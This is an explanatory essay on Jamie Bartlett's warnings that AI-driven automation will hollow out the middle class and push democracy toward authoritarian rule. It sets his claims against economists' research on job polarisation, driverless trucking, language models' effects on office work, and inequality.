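# Jamie Bartlett on automation, job loss and authoritarian politics

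## Who Jamie Bartlett is and what he argued

Jamie Bartlett is a British technology writer and broadcaster. First as presenter of the BBC series *Secrets of Silicon Valley* (2017) and then in a 2018 book, he warned that artificial intelligence could put large numbers of people out of work, shrink the middle class and leave democracy too weak to last in its present form. His worry about work concerns automation, meaning machines or software taking over tasks that people did for pay, such as driving trucks or reading medical scans. The television series presented automation alongside a separate issue, companies using apps to cut their drivers' earnings.

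Bartlett started out as an optimist about digital technology. He joined the British think tank Demos in 2008 and wrote pamphlets there about how the technology would revive a tired political system. According to the author's note for the American edition of his *How to Talk to AI* (2027), he founded a research centre in 2010 that designed AI software to study social trends. The description fits the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media at Demos, which he was directing when he published his warning about democracy. By then he had spent years working with the kind of tools that worried him. His earlier books were *The Dark Net* (2014), on the hidden corners of the internet, and *Radicals Chasing Utopia* (2017), on fringe political movements. None of this work was in labour economics, and on jobs he relies on his interviews and his reading of economists.

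In *Internet Subcultures and the Social Media Rage Machine* (2026), an episode of the podcast Jimmy's Jobs of the Future, Bartlett said he avoids overt political positions so that he can reach audiences as different as those of the Guardian and the Telegraph.

### Two systems with different rules

Bartlett argued in *The People Vs Tech* (April 2018) that in the coming years either tech would destroy democracy and the social order, or politics would impose its authority on the digital world. He thought tech was winning. He used "technology" to mean the products of Silicon Valley (social media platforms, big data, mobile technology and AI), which excludes power looms and MRI scanners. He used "democracy" to mean only liberal representative democracy in mature Western countries.

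Bartlett argues that democracy and digital technology run on different rules. Democratic institutions developed alongside nation states, hierarchies, deference and industrial economies. Digital technology is decentralised, little constrained by borders, driven by data and growing exponentially. It also benefits from network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people join it. "Democracy wasn't designed for this," Bartlett writes. He cites the internet pioneer John Perry Barlow, who told governments in his 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* that their legal concepts are based on matter and that cyberspace contains none. Bartlett replies that democracy is based on matter too, and that an anti-democratic impulse survives beneath the technology industry's talk of connection and community.

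The book is milder than its opening suggests. Bartlett grants that digital technology has made people better informed, wealthier and in some ways happier. He found the technologists he met "rarely evil", but thinks their sincerity makes them more dangerous. He likens them to the French revolutionaries, who also wanted to build a society on abstract principles. He does not want to smash the machines, partly because he thinks democracies must win a technological arms race with Russia and China. The book ends with 20 ideas for saving democracy.

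Bartlett is imprecise about when the crisis will come. In the introduction he expects the contradictions between democracy and technology to play out "within a generation or two". Kirkus Reviews' *People vs. Tech*, a review of the American edition, put his estimate at less than two decades. The shorter period ends before 2038 and two generations could last past the middle of the century, so neither has passed yet.

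Bartlett argues that democracy rests on six pillars: active citizens who can make moral judgements for themselves; a shared culture, with an agreed reality and a spirit of compromise; free and trusted elections; stakeholder equality, by which he means manageable inequality and a sizeable middle class; a competitive economy with an independent civil society; and trust in a sovereign authority that can enforce the people's will and still answers to them. The six main chapters follow this order, so the fourth, "Driverless Democracy", covers stakeholder equality.

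Automation is therefore one of the book's several targets. The Kirkus reviewer summarized the threats as data collection, manipulative advertising, hacked elections and people handing over moral and political reasoning to machines, and did not mention jobs.

The thesis about different rules also explains less about jobs than about the rest of the book's subjects. Network effects help to explain why so many people end up on the same social media platform, but not why a warehouse would replace a packer with a robot. That decision depends on cost, as it did for factory owners long before Silicon Valley existed. Bartlett partly concedes this when he writes that there is nothing particularly new about unemployment, although it is taking a new form. Judging whether AI will displace the middle class requires evidence about work, which the clash of systems does not provide.

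### The argument in four steps

Bartlett does not number his steps, but the argument about work runs in this order:

1. AI removes middle-income jobs.
2. Income shifts from the people who held those jobs to the owners of the technology and a few highly skilled workers.
3. A shrunken middle class weakens democracy.
4. Politics turns authoritarian.

Bartlett treats these steps very unevenly in the introduction. He writes boldly of "the prospect of mass unemployment" as robots displace humans who need breaks. This goes further than predicting a loss of middle-income jobs, because those jobs can shrink while nearly everyone stays employed, if high-paid and low-paid work both grow. Economists call this pattern job polarisation. He says little about where the money goes, and only includes economic equality in a list of things that people have already allowed technology to undermine. The claim that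 losing the middle class harms democracy follows from treating a sizeable middle class as one of the pillars that make democracy work, so the dispute is over whether democracy needs one.

Any step in Bartlett's argument could fail to lead to the next. A government could tax the owners of the machines and pay the workers the machines displace, so that jobs disappeared without inequality rising. A country could become much more unequal and still have sound courts and elections. Authoritarianism could also have other causes, and Bartlett himself suggests several, since he thinks technology threatens the other five pillars of democracy as well. So an authoritarian turn would not by itself show that automation had caused it.

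The word "authoritarian" covers two different outcomes. The more familiar one is the strongman, a leader who claims personal authority to override courts, parliaments and the press. In this version, people who have lost work or standing, or fear they will, turn to populism, which sets a decent "people" against a corrupt elite and offers simple answers. They vote for someone who promises to fight that elite, and the winner then overrides the institutions that limit a leader's power. Populism alone does not amount to strongman rule, because a populist can win office, lose the next election and leave.

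In the introduction, Bartlett fears that democracy will become a "shell democracy" run by smart machines and a new elite of "authoritarian technocrats", experts who govern with the machines' help while elections continue but decide very little. He does not expect a repeat of the 1930s, which he calls "everyone's favourite analogy". He calls the new elite "progressive", in inverted commas, so he is not picturing the nationalist right. He thinks the worst of it is that many people would prefer this arrangement, since it would probably give them more prosperity and security than they have now.

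The two outcomes call for different evidence. If job losses produce strongmen, the effect should be visible in how people vote where machines have replaced workers. Rule by technocrats could arrive without a voter revolt, because it depends on people being fairly content. It is also hard to reconcile with mass unemployment, since people out of work are not obviously more prosperous unless the new elite shares out a good part of the profits from automation.

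### "The Disruptors"

The television series began eight months before the book came out, when BBC Two showed the first episode, "The Disruptors", on 6 August 2017. The title refers to disruption, Silicon Valley's word for its method, which rests on the belief that progress comes from tearing up the world as it is. Bartlett visits Uber's offices in San Francisco, where he hears that the company is improving cities. He then goes to Hyderabad in India, where drivers' earnings have fallen and, according to the BBC's synopsis, this has driven some of them to suicide. He then looks at Airbnb and its opponents in Barcelona, and at how Apple and Google deal with government and tax.

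The programme turns to automation only after the halfway point, for the last 25 minutes or so. Bartlett rides in a truck that drives itself for more than a hundred miles of highway. He meets Jeremy Howard, founder of the medical AI company Enlitic, whose software looks for cancer in CT scans. Howard warns of an economic shock coming faster than anyone has realised. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and later famous as the head of OpenAI, talks about what automation will do to work and income. Finally, Bartlett meets Antonio García Martínez on an island. García Martínez, a former Facebook executive, keeps a gun because he fears social breakdown.

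The film moves from Uber's drivers in Hyderabad, who still have work but on worse terms, to a self-driving truck meant to replace the driver, and then to Howard's software, which competes with specialist doctors, who earn well above the middle of the income scale. The truck and the software both use machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. The film treats AI as different from earlier machinery because it could take over jobs that had looked safe when nobody could spell out how people do them.

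The film adds a sense of speed and some particular people and trades to what the book's introduction covers. It is weak evidence about the labour market. Howard and Altman both built or funded the technology they described, and García Martínez had come out of the same industry. People who sell automation benefit when it sounds powerful. The programme outline names no labour economist. The film also ends with social breakdown, not with rule by a strongman or by technocrats as the book does.

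The second half of the BBC series, "The Persuasion Machine", came a week later. In it, Bartlett looked at how Donald Trump had won the American presidency, and his explanation was Facebook. He interviewed Theresa Hong, who ran digital content for the Trump campaign, and Alexander Nix, chief executive of the data firm Cambridge Analytica, about using data on voters' habits and personalities to tailor messages to them. Lost jobs do not appear in the episode's outline. Bartlett thus covered automation in one 2017 film and Trump's victory in the other, and did not argue in either that automation helped to cause the victory.

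Peter Bloom, one of the Open University's academic consultants on the series, used language close to Bartlett's later forecast. The university's *New series explores the dark reality behind the disruption economy* (2017) quoted Bloom, who saw a choice between a future that would be "empowering, democratic and fair" and one that would be "dystopian, authoritarian and run by elites".

### From robots to chatbots

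*The People Vs Tech* won the 2019 Transmission Prize and was longlisted for the Orwell Prize for Political Writing. Bartlett's best-known work since then has been about fraud and life online. In *Jamie Bartlett*, a biography for a 2027 conference, Thiele highlights two of his BBC podcast series, *Everything is Fake* and *The Missing Cryptoqueen*, the second of which exposed a cryptocurrency scam worth billions of dollars.

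Bartlett returned to AI in April 2026 with *How to Talk to AI (And How Not To)* (Bartlett, 2026), which became a Sunday Times bestseller. The book is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and includes chapters on creativity, on tricking chatbots into breaking their own rules, and on love. The publisher's description lists the dangers as conspiracies, delusions, psychosis and manipulation. It mentions work as a place where some people use AI to "turbo-charge their productivity".

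His interviews about the book have a similar emphasis. In the outline of *How To Talk to AI* (2026), the April episode of the podcast Jimmy's Jobs of the Future, Bartlett presents skill with language as a career advantage. The episode also includes a few minutes on "AI slop", the poor machine-written text that piles up in offices, and the "productivity paradox", the old puzzle of technology spreading through workplaces without a matching rise in output. Job loss is not among the listed topics, although a podcast about employment would have been a natural place to repeat the old warning. In *How To Talk To AI With Jamie Bartlett*, Marr asked how people can use chatbots without losing their own judgement. Crooked Media's *Can AI really be your friend?* covered companionship.

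Bartlett sent out five issues of his newsletter, *How to Survive the Internet*, between about August 2025 and June 2026, none with a headline about employment. He wrote about ChatGPT users who dreaded the next upgrade, the oddities of language models, his new book, a Los Angeles jury's finding that Meta and Google were liable for harm from addictive products, and whether AI might kill everyone.

It is unclear from the available sources whether Bartlett has dropped the warning. The third chapter of his 2026 book, "Work and the Professions", runs to 22 pages, but neither the publisher's description nor the interview outlines include his predictions from it. He may repeat his 2018 forecast, soften it or leave it out. His emphasis has shifted from what machines would do to a whole class of workers, and to the political system that relied on them, to mostly offering advice to individuals who use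 chatbots. Penguin still sells the older book with the line that the middle class "is being eroded".

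## Which jobs would go: Bartlett's prediction and economists' forecasts

Economists were measuring the decline of middle-paid work well before Bartlett wrote about it. Much of the research came from David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who sorted jobs by the tasks they involve. A routine job consists mostly of tasks that follow rules a programmer can write down, such as filing, bookkeeping or repeating one step on an assembly line. From the 1980s, computers and computer-controlled machines did more and more of this work.

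Computerisation led to job polarisation because many routine jobs paid near the middle of the scale. Computers also took over routine chores from professionals at the top, leaving them more time for the decisions that earned their fees. Cleaners, cooks and home carers did physical work that nobody could reduce to rules. Their jobs survived and multiplied, but their pay stayed low because most people can learn the work quickly. Autor told Mounk, in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, that computerisation "hollowed out the middle" and moved many people into services.

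Polarisation need not raise unemployment. In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 40 have middle-paid jobs, and software takes over 20 of those jobs. Eight of the people who lose them move into new technical and managerial posts, and the other 12 find work in kitchens, warehouses and care homes.

| Pay band | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 38 |
| Middle | 40 | 20 |
| Low | 30 | 42 |
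| Out of work | 0 | 0 |

Half the jobs in the middle have gone. Everyone still has a job, though 12 people earn less than they did. If those 12 had found no other work, unemployment would be 12 per cent and the town would need different remedies.

Real economies reshuffle jobs on this scale. Morgan, of Leeds Beckett University, cites a count by the consultancy Deloitte showing that British employment rose by 3 million between 2001 and 2016 but fell in 160 of 366 occupations. The count does not sort those occupations by pay, so it is evidence that employment shifted between occupations, but not necessarily that it polarised into high-paid and low-paid work.

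Some economists doubt that the middle of the job market was disappearing at all. In *Robots vs the Underclass*, Judis (2015) compared Autor's account with that of Stephen Rose, who classified American jobs by the skill they required. In Rose's figures, managerial and professional jobs grew from 22 to 35 per cent of the workforce between 1967 and 2007, while middle-skill jobs fell only from 39 to 36 per cent and low-skill jobs fell from 39 to 29 per cent. Much of the disagreement is over factory workers, whom Autor counted as middle-skilled and Rose as low-skilled workers on good union wages. Autor's method seems better for Bartlett's purposes, because a family's place in the middle class depends more on its income than on how hard the job was to learn.

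By 2014, however, Autor no longer expected the trend to go on forever. Many middle-paid jobs mix routine tasks with tasks that require flexibility or contact with people, and he thought those jobs would last.

### Two predictions in one

Bartlett adopted Autor's image of a barbell-shaped job market. In *A tale of two Valleys*, Bartlett (2017) wrote that well-paid knowledge jobs and "loads of low-paid service sector jobs" would remain, while jobs in between, such as those in trucking, manufacturing, journalism and logistics, declined sharply. He contrasted Facebook, which had around 12,000 full-time staff, with General Motors, which at its peak was worth half as much and employed almost half a million people. The comparison shows that a very valuable company can now employ few people, but not what everyone else would do for a living.

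Bartlett described the same path for drivers a few months later, in an early 2018 article that Madan reposted as *Neo-Luddism of the XXI century*. In it he ridicules the idea that truckers in their fifties will retrain as web developers. He expects many of them to drift into "more precarious, piecemeal, low-paid work", which fits the barbell pattern because they would be employed but poorer.

At other times he spoke of people having no work at all. The book's introduction warns of mass unemployment, and in The Times of Israel's *Is digital technology leading us into a new dark age?* Bartlett said that millions might be out of work. Yet when the interviewer asked which of his six threats worried him most, he chose the possible collapse of the middle classes through automation, along with rising inequality. Seidler (2018), in *Book Review*, described the book's fourth chapter as both a view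 of a "jobless future" and a warning about the hollowing out of "routine cognitive" jobs, desk work that follows set procedures.

Polarisation is the better supported of the two predictions. It is also enough for the rest of Bartlett's argument, which requires only a smaller middle class. Autor's research gave little support to the prediction of mass unemployment. According to Slashdot's *Central Bankers Warned of Possible Economic Robocalypse*, Autor's verdict in the summer of 2017 was "not Robocalypse now", though perhaps later.

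### Driverless trucks

Trucking is Bartlett's main example, but it fits Autor's theory badly. The list of jobs that Judis adapted from Autor groups truck drivers with electricians and mechanics, as skilled workers whose tasks are hard to turn into instructions. A driver has to cope with roadworks, ice and other people's mistakes. Bartlett expected machine learning to overcome this obstacle.

The truck he rode in for the BBC film came from Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up run by Stefan Seltz-Axmacher. Starsky planned for the truck to steer itself on the highway and for a person in an office to take over by video link for the last miles. In 2017, Seltz-Axmacher said that ideally one person would watch 18 to 20 trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*. If that had worked, trucking would have needed far fewer drivers,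 and those who remained would have worked indoors.

Starsky ran a truck with nobody inside on a public highway in 2019, according to the founder's timeline in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes Its Final Bow*. It closed in 2020 after failing to find new investors or a buyer. Seltz-Axmacher blamed bad timing, a slump in freight and the technology. He said that supervised machine learning, in which people label the examples that a program learns from, had not lived up to the hype, and that self-driving cars were still "at least 10 years away".

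That second forecast was too gloomy. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Taxi drivers, whom Bartlett also expected to lose work, therefore face a real competitor. Highways remain difficult, at least legally. Waymo decided in November to suspend freeway driving for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

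Driverless freight has started too, on a much smaller scale. Trucks from Aurora, the leading American developer, had driven a total of 440,000 autonomous miles by June, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). A long-haul driver covers very roughly 100,000 miles a year, so that total is about a year's work for four or five drivers. Aurora released cheaper second-generation hardware in July and wants 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million.

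More driverless trucks may follow soon. The freight carrier Hirschbach has preliminarily agreed to add 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028. Aurora's manufacturing partner Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports.

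None of this had eliminated truck driving as a job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.75 million drivers of heavy trucks in May 2017 and just over 2 million in May 2023. Even if each of Aurora's 200 trucks did the work of three drivers, they would replace about 600 people, or three in every 10,000. Carriers also have trouble filling jobs. Seltz-Axmacher told Park, in *Q&A*, that the main challenge in North American freight was finding people willing to spend a month at a time in a truck. Early driverless trucks may therefore fill vacancies before they displace any working drivers.

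Estimates of the threatened workforce vary widely. The BBC programme gave a figure of 3.5 million American truck drivers, whereas Fortune (2017) gave 1.8 million. The gap is probably a matter of definition, since higher counts usually include drivers of delivery vans and other light trucks. A reprint of an article Bartlett wrote in August 2017 puts taxi drivers and truckers at around 17 per cent of the adult workforce. Autor puts American employment at 155 to 160 million, so 17 per cent would be at least 26 million drivers, while the programme's 3.5 million is a little over 2 per cent.

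Job losses can still matter when they affect only 2 per cent of the workforce. The United States lost about 4 million manufacturing jobs in the seven years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, some of them because of Chinese competition, and Autor has spent much of his career documenting the damage. Those losses were harmful because they came quickly and were concentrated in particular towns. Trucking jobs are more spread out, though Fortune found that drivers held 5.6 per cent of the jobs in Joplin, Missouri.

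### Why one forecast was five times another

When Bartlett was writing, the best-known figure in the debate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on data about how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one required.

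Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that about 9 per cent of jobs could be automated. They objected that Frey and Osborne gave everyone with the same job title the same risk, even though their tasks differ. One bookkeeper may spend the week entering figures, while another spends half of it calming clients and chasing missing receipts. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and found that few did only tasks that could be automated.

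Both teams estimated what machines could do, not what employers would pay for. John Hawksworth, chief economist at the accountancy firm PwC, said in 2017 that a robot can be feasible without being economically attractive. IBTimes UK quoted him alongside a much more extreme forecast from Antonio García Martínez, the former Facebook executive in Bartlett's film, who expected half of humanity to have no job within 30 years.

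The 47 per cent figure also supports Bartlett's prediction less well than it appears to. Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage work in the near future. If they were right, the number of low-paid jobs would shrink along with those in the middle, and displaced clerks would have fewer jobs to fall back on. That would make unemployment more likely, but it would not produce the barbell-shaped economy Bartlett described.

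### Language models and office work

Chatbots changed the debate after 2022 because they are good at work people do with words and code. Autor explains the change with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Nobody can write out the rules for making a persuasive argument, so older software could not make one, but language models can.

Machines can now do work that once looked safe, as Bartlett and Jeremy Howard warned in 2017. That supports Bartlett's case, but it also weakens it, because there is less reason to expect middle-paid jobs to suffer most once a machine can manage without rules. Routine jobs were vulnerable because they followed rules, and they happened to cluster in the middle of the pay scale.

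Of the four trades Bartlett listed in 2017, only journalism consists mainly of reading and writing. In *What We Do For a Living*, Yang quotes at length the economist Molly Kinder, who thinks AI can most directly replace "cognitive work performed at a computer" in offices and professions. Kinder expects a messy period in which losses cluster in specific, desirable jobs. Many of those jobs pay well above the middle of the pay range. Bartlett's book is closer to Kinder's view than his list is, because its "routine cognitive" jobs are office jobs. But junior lawyers and programmers belong at the upper end of his barbell.

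Studies of AI's effect on employment so far disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks with those in which it could do few. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The paper allows for shocks that hit whole firms, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and that effect is hard to remove completely.

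In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had spread widely and saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average. In the first version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 per cent.

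Both results can be true. If firms keep their current staff but hire fewer beginners, most workers' pay and hours will look normal while graduates struggle to get a first job. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, working with Kinder, reported that the mix of occupations among American workers had changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet spread. The researchers saw no clear disruption from AI, but a measure that broad could easily miss trouble confined to people in their early twenties.

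All three studies describe the effects of models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor guides to what comes next. Anton Korinek, an economist who expects rapid progress, thinks harm will reach many workers before institutions can adapt. *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do* (2026) contrasts this view with that of "rearview economists", who judge AI by the slow spread of earlier technologies. It gives the example of consulting, where one firm's use of AI to do its junior associates' research faster and more cheaply puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. AI tools can also help install other AI tools, which removes some of what slowed the spread of electricity and computers.

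Autor is less alarmed, but no longer dismissive. He thinks a world in which labour has no value is unlikely and a long way off, and he expects hands-on work to need people for decades. He also warns against assuming that jobs exposed to automation are doomed. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, so many more people could drive for a living, and existing taxi drivers faced more competition. In accounting, computers took over the bookkeeping and left people with planning and forecasting. The number of bank tellers rose at first as cash machines spread, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them, but it later fell. A stable headcount a few years after a technology arrives may therefore be a poor guide to an occupation's future.

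### Thirty bad years

The oldest objection to forecasts of this kind is that new jobs have always appeared. Nigel Shadbolt, the computer scientist who heads Jesus College, Oxford, likes to say that no one's mother was an SEO analyst (someone who helps websites rank higher in search results). He says the Luddites "have been wrong for 200 years and counting" (Schulenburg, 2018, *Tech pioneers and the neo-Luddite revolution*).

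The 1930s are often used as an example. President Roosevelt told Americans in 1935 that the economy might never reabsorb all the workers displaced by machines. The New York Review of Books notes that unemployment fell from a peak of nearly 24 per cent in 1932 to less than 5 per cent within a decade. By 1942, though, the United States was at war, and the government was hiring soldiers and buying weapons on an enormous scale. The recovery shows that mass unemployment can end, but it is weaker evidence that this happens without government help.

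In the BBC film, Howard answered that we can learn nothing from one industrial revolution about a "totally unrelated" one. Bartlett was more careful and accepted that things might improve in the end. He told The Times of Israel that anyone who has read much about the Industrial Revolution knows that "for the first 30 years, it was a disaster for nearly everybody". His argument would hold even if the job losses were temporary, as long as the transition lasted long enough to ruin people's working lives, and perhaps their politics.

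Economic historians partly support him. Charles Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), estimated that the living standard of the average British working-class family rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12 per cent. Gregory Clark has found larger gains, so the size of the increase is still in dispute.

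On these figures, "a disaster for nearly everybody" is too strong, at least for pay. The average worker became slightly better off, though very slowly, while most of the gains went to others. War and rapid population growth also held wages down, so machines were not the only cause. Real wages don't measure child labour or filthy, crowded towns, which Bartlett may have had in mind. His description best fits the hand-loom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

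But thirty years may be too short. Allen's period of near-stagnant wages lasted about sixty years, longer than most people's working lives. Autor makes a similar point about skills. The factories that made weavers' expertise worthless hired children and unmarried women, and it took decades for new kinds of work to appear that used a later generation's reading and arithmetic.

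## Inequality, the people left behind and the need for a middle class

Bartlett expects that when an employer replaces a worker with a machine, most of the money once spent on wages will go to the machine's owner. In Seidler's summary of the book's fourth chapter, employers do not have to share profits with machines, unions lose power and earnings shift towards the owners of capital. Economists would call this a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

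Bartlett fears that people in a more unequal society will trust each other less and start fewer businesses, while a rich elite lives apart from everyone else. He also told The Times of Israel that "rich people end up starting to buy democracy," and pointed to Latin America as a region where extreme inequality goes with weak democracy. He added that he might be wrong.

In the same interview he said the threat to free elections, which was widely reported in 2018, was only the most topical of the six threats he identified. He ranked it below the possible collapse of the middle classes and rising inequality, which he thinks leads to many other problems. The sociologist David Beer, in *The People Vs Tech by Jamie Bartlett*, also saw growing inequality as the book's central concern.

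### Truckers, clerks and gig workers

Bartlett's usual example of someone left behind is the trucker whom technologists tell to retrain. He told McCormack (2019), in *the dark side of silicon valley*, that a 50-year-old driver from South Dakota who never went to college was more likely to sabotage driverless trucks than to retrain, perhaps by painting over road markings so that the software misread them.

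He was also more cautious about unemployment in that interview than in the book. He said the question was whether people could adapt quickly enough, and he set aside the idea of a jobless society.

Bartlett also counts clerical workers and the "precariat" among the people left behind. The precariat are people whose work and income are insecure, including gig workers who get their jobs one at a time through an app. Like the Uber drivers in the BBC film, gig workers are hurt by worse terms, not by being replaced by machines. Halting automation would not raise their pay, but a stronger union or a legal minimum might.

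Bartlett also described to McCormack a kind of inequality that wage statistics would miss. He expects companies to sell internet-connected household goods cheaply in return for the owner's data. Richer families would pay extra for a fridge that does not monitor them, while poorer families would live with more surveillance and more precisely targeted selling.

### How much of the inequality comes from automation

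When Bartlett was asked for proof that technology increases inequality, he recommended *The Second Machine Age* (2014) by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT. They argued that digital technology makes countries richer but favours skilled workers over less skilled ones, owners of capital over workers, and a few superstars over everyone else. Superstars win because a company can sell the best program to the whole world at almost no extra cost.

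More recent work gives Bartlett firmer support. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) attributes 52 per cent of the increase in between-group inequality to automation. Between-group inequality means the pay gaps between kinds of worker, such as graduates and people who left education after high school. The figure excludes pay gaps within each group, which automation narrowed in the groups most exposed to it.

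Part of the damage came from the loss of rents, economists' term for pay above what a worker could get elsewhere. Suppose a factory worker earns $30 an hour and could earn only $20 in another job. A machine that does the work for $25 an hour saves the employer $5 and costs the worker $10. The country is $5 an hour worse off, because it now spends $25 to replace someone whose time is worth $20 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation tends to replace workers in such well-paid jobs, and that lost rents explain a fifth of its effect on inequality.

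That finding makes it harder to separate automation from the decline of unions. When a union wins high wages, the employer has a reason to buy machines, and being able to buy them weakens the union's bargaining position.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with ties to the labour movement, blames political choices instead. Median pay, including benefits and adjusted for inflation, rose from $20.48 an hour in 1979 to $23.15 in 2017. If it had kept pace with productivity, it would have reached $33.10. The institute attributes 55 per cent of the gap to weaker collective bargaining, trade policy that favoured corporations, and governments that tolerated too much unemployment. It attributes another 20 per cent to changes such as weaker overtime rules and contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. It concludes that automation has had no effect on median wages for at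 least 25 years.

The 52 and 55 per cent figures are shares of different things, so both could be right. Automation could widen the gap between graduates and factory workers while policy held down the typical worker's pay. The two accounts still conflict over whether automation hurt middle earners at all. The institute has the better case on top pay. Between 1979 and 2019, wages at the 95th percentile (higher than those of 95 per cent of workers) rose by 63 per cent, while those of the top 1 per cent rose by 160 per cent. Replacing clerks and welders does not obviously explain why executives pulled so far ahead of other well-paid professionals.

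Seidler was disappointed that the book did not engage more deeply with the political framework in which capitalism thrives. Bartlett chose not to, writing in the introduction that this was not another "whinge about rapacious capitalists". The choice weakens his diagnosis, because governments strongly influence who gains from automation when they set the minimum wage, union rules and taxes on profits. French companies could buy the same computers and robots as American ones, yet income inequality rose far less in France.

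### Pay gaps since 2020

American pay gaps have recently narrowed even as technology advanced. When employers struggled to find staff after the worst of the pandemic, young workers without degrees moved to better-paying firms, and pay at the bottom rose quickly. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) estimated that this reversed about a third of the rise in wage inequality over the previous four decades, which they revised to about a quarter in the April 2024 version. According to Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, most of the narrowing had lasted to November 2025, although the lowest wages barely grew in real terms that year.

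The lowest-paid workers gained ground on both middle and top earners, which counts against any simple rule that more technology means more inequality. But this did little for the middle class Bartlett is concerned about. *Rapid wage growth at the bottom has offset rising US inequality* (2022) found that even before the pandemic, low earners were catching up while workers in the middle were not closing the gap with those at the top.

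AI may narrow wage gaps further. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models the American labour market using the skills, jobs and wages of people whom a government survey had followed since 1979. Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task. Simplification matters most for inequality because it lets less skilled people do work that used to be beyond them. For example, a clerk can take on some of a lawyer's work if software drafts the contract.

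In Althoff and Reichardt's scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the 90–10 ratio falls by 24 per cent. The ratio compares a wage near the top of the scale with one near the bottom, so a gap of five to one would shrink to 3.8 to one. When they allow for the slower spread of AI among less skilled workers, the ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent. Administrative jobs shrink sharply in the model, as Bartlett would expect.

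A wage ratio leaves out profits, where Bartlett thinks the money will go. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, models wealth as well as wages. In the model, AI can reduce wage inequality by displacing highly paid workers, yet increase wealth inequality because those workers own more of the shares and other assets that rise in value. A lawyer with a large portfolio may therefore fare better than a clerk with no savings. Models of this kind depend heavily on their assumptions, but the result is a reason not to treat narrower pay gaps as an answer to Bartlett.

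### Does democracy need a middle class?

The idea that a middle class keeps politics stable is at least as old as Aristotle. Its best-known modern version comes from the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who argued in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) that richer countries are more likely to sustain democracy, partly because they have a larger middle class. In his view, politics in a country where most people are poor becomes a fight between a small elite and everyone else. Growth enlarges the middle class, whose voters reward moderate parties and punish extreme ones.

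Bartlett's version focuses on institutions. He described the middle class to The Times of Israel as a tax-paying base that supports the rule of law. He said he did not know how a democracy would work without a middle class, which does not show that it could not work.

Middle classes have not always defended democracy. Many middle-class people in Bangkok welcomed the coup that removed Thailand's elected government in 2006. Lipset himself argued in *Political Man* (1960) that fascism drew its main support from the middle class, especially small businessmen who felt squeezed between big companies and organised labour. A middle class that fears decline may be more dangerous to democracy than a small one that feels secure. This supports Bartlett's case about automation but complicates his claim that democracy needs a sizeable middle class.

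Recent research has concentrated on inequality, which is easier to compare across countries. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied democracies around the world and found that economic inequality was among the strongest predictors of where and when democratic norms and institutions gradually weakened. According to Washington Monthly, Stokes reports in a later book, *The Backsliders*, that the link held across many measures of inequality and a hundred statistical models.

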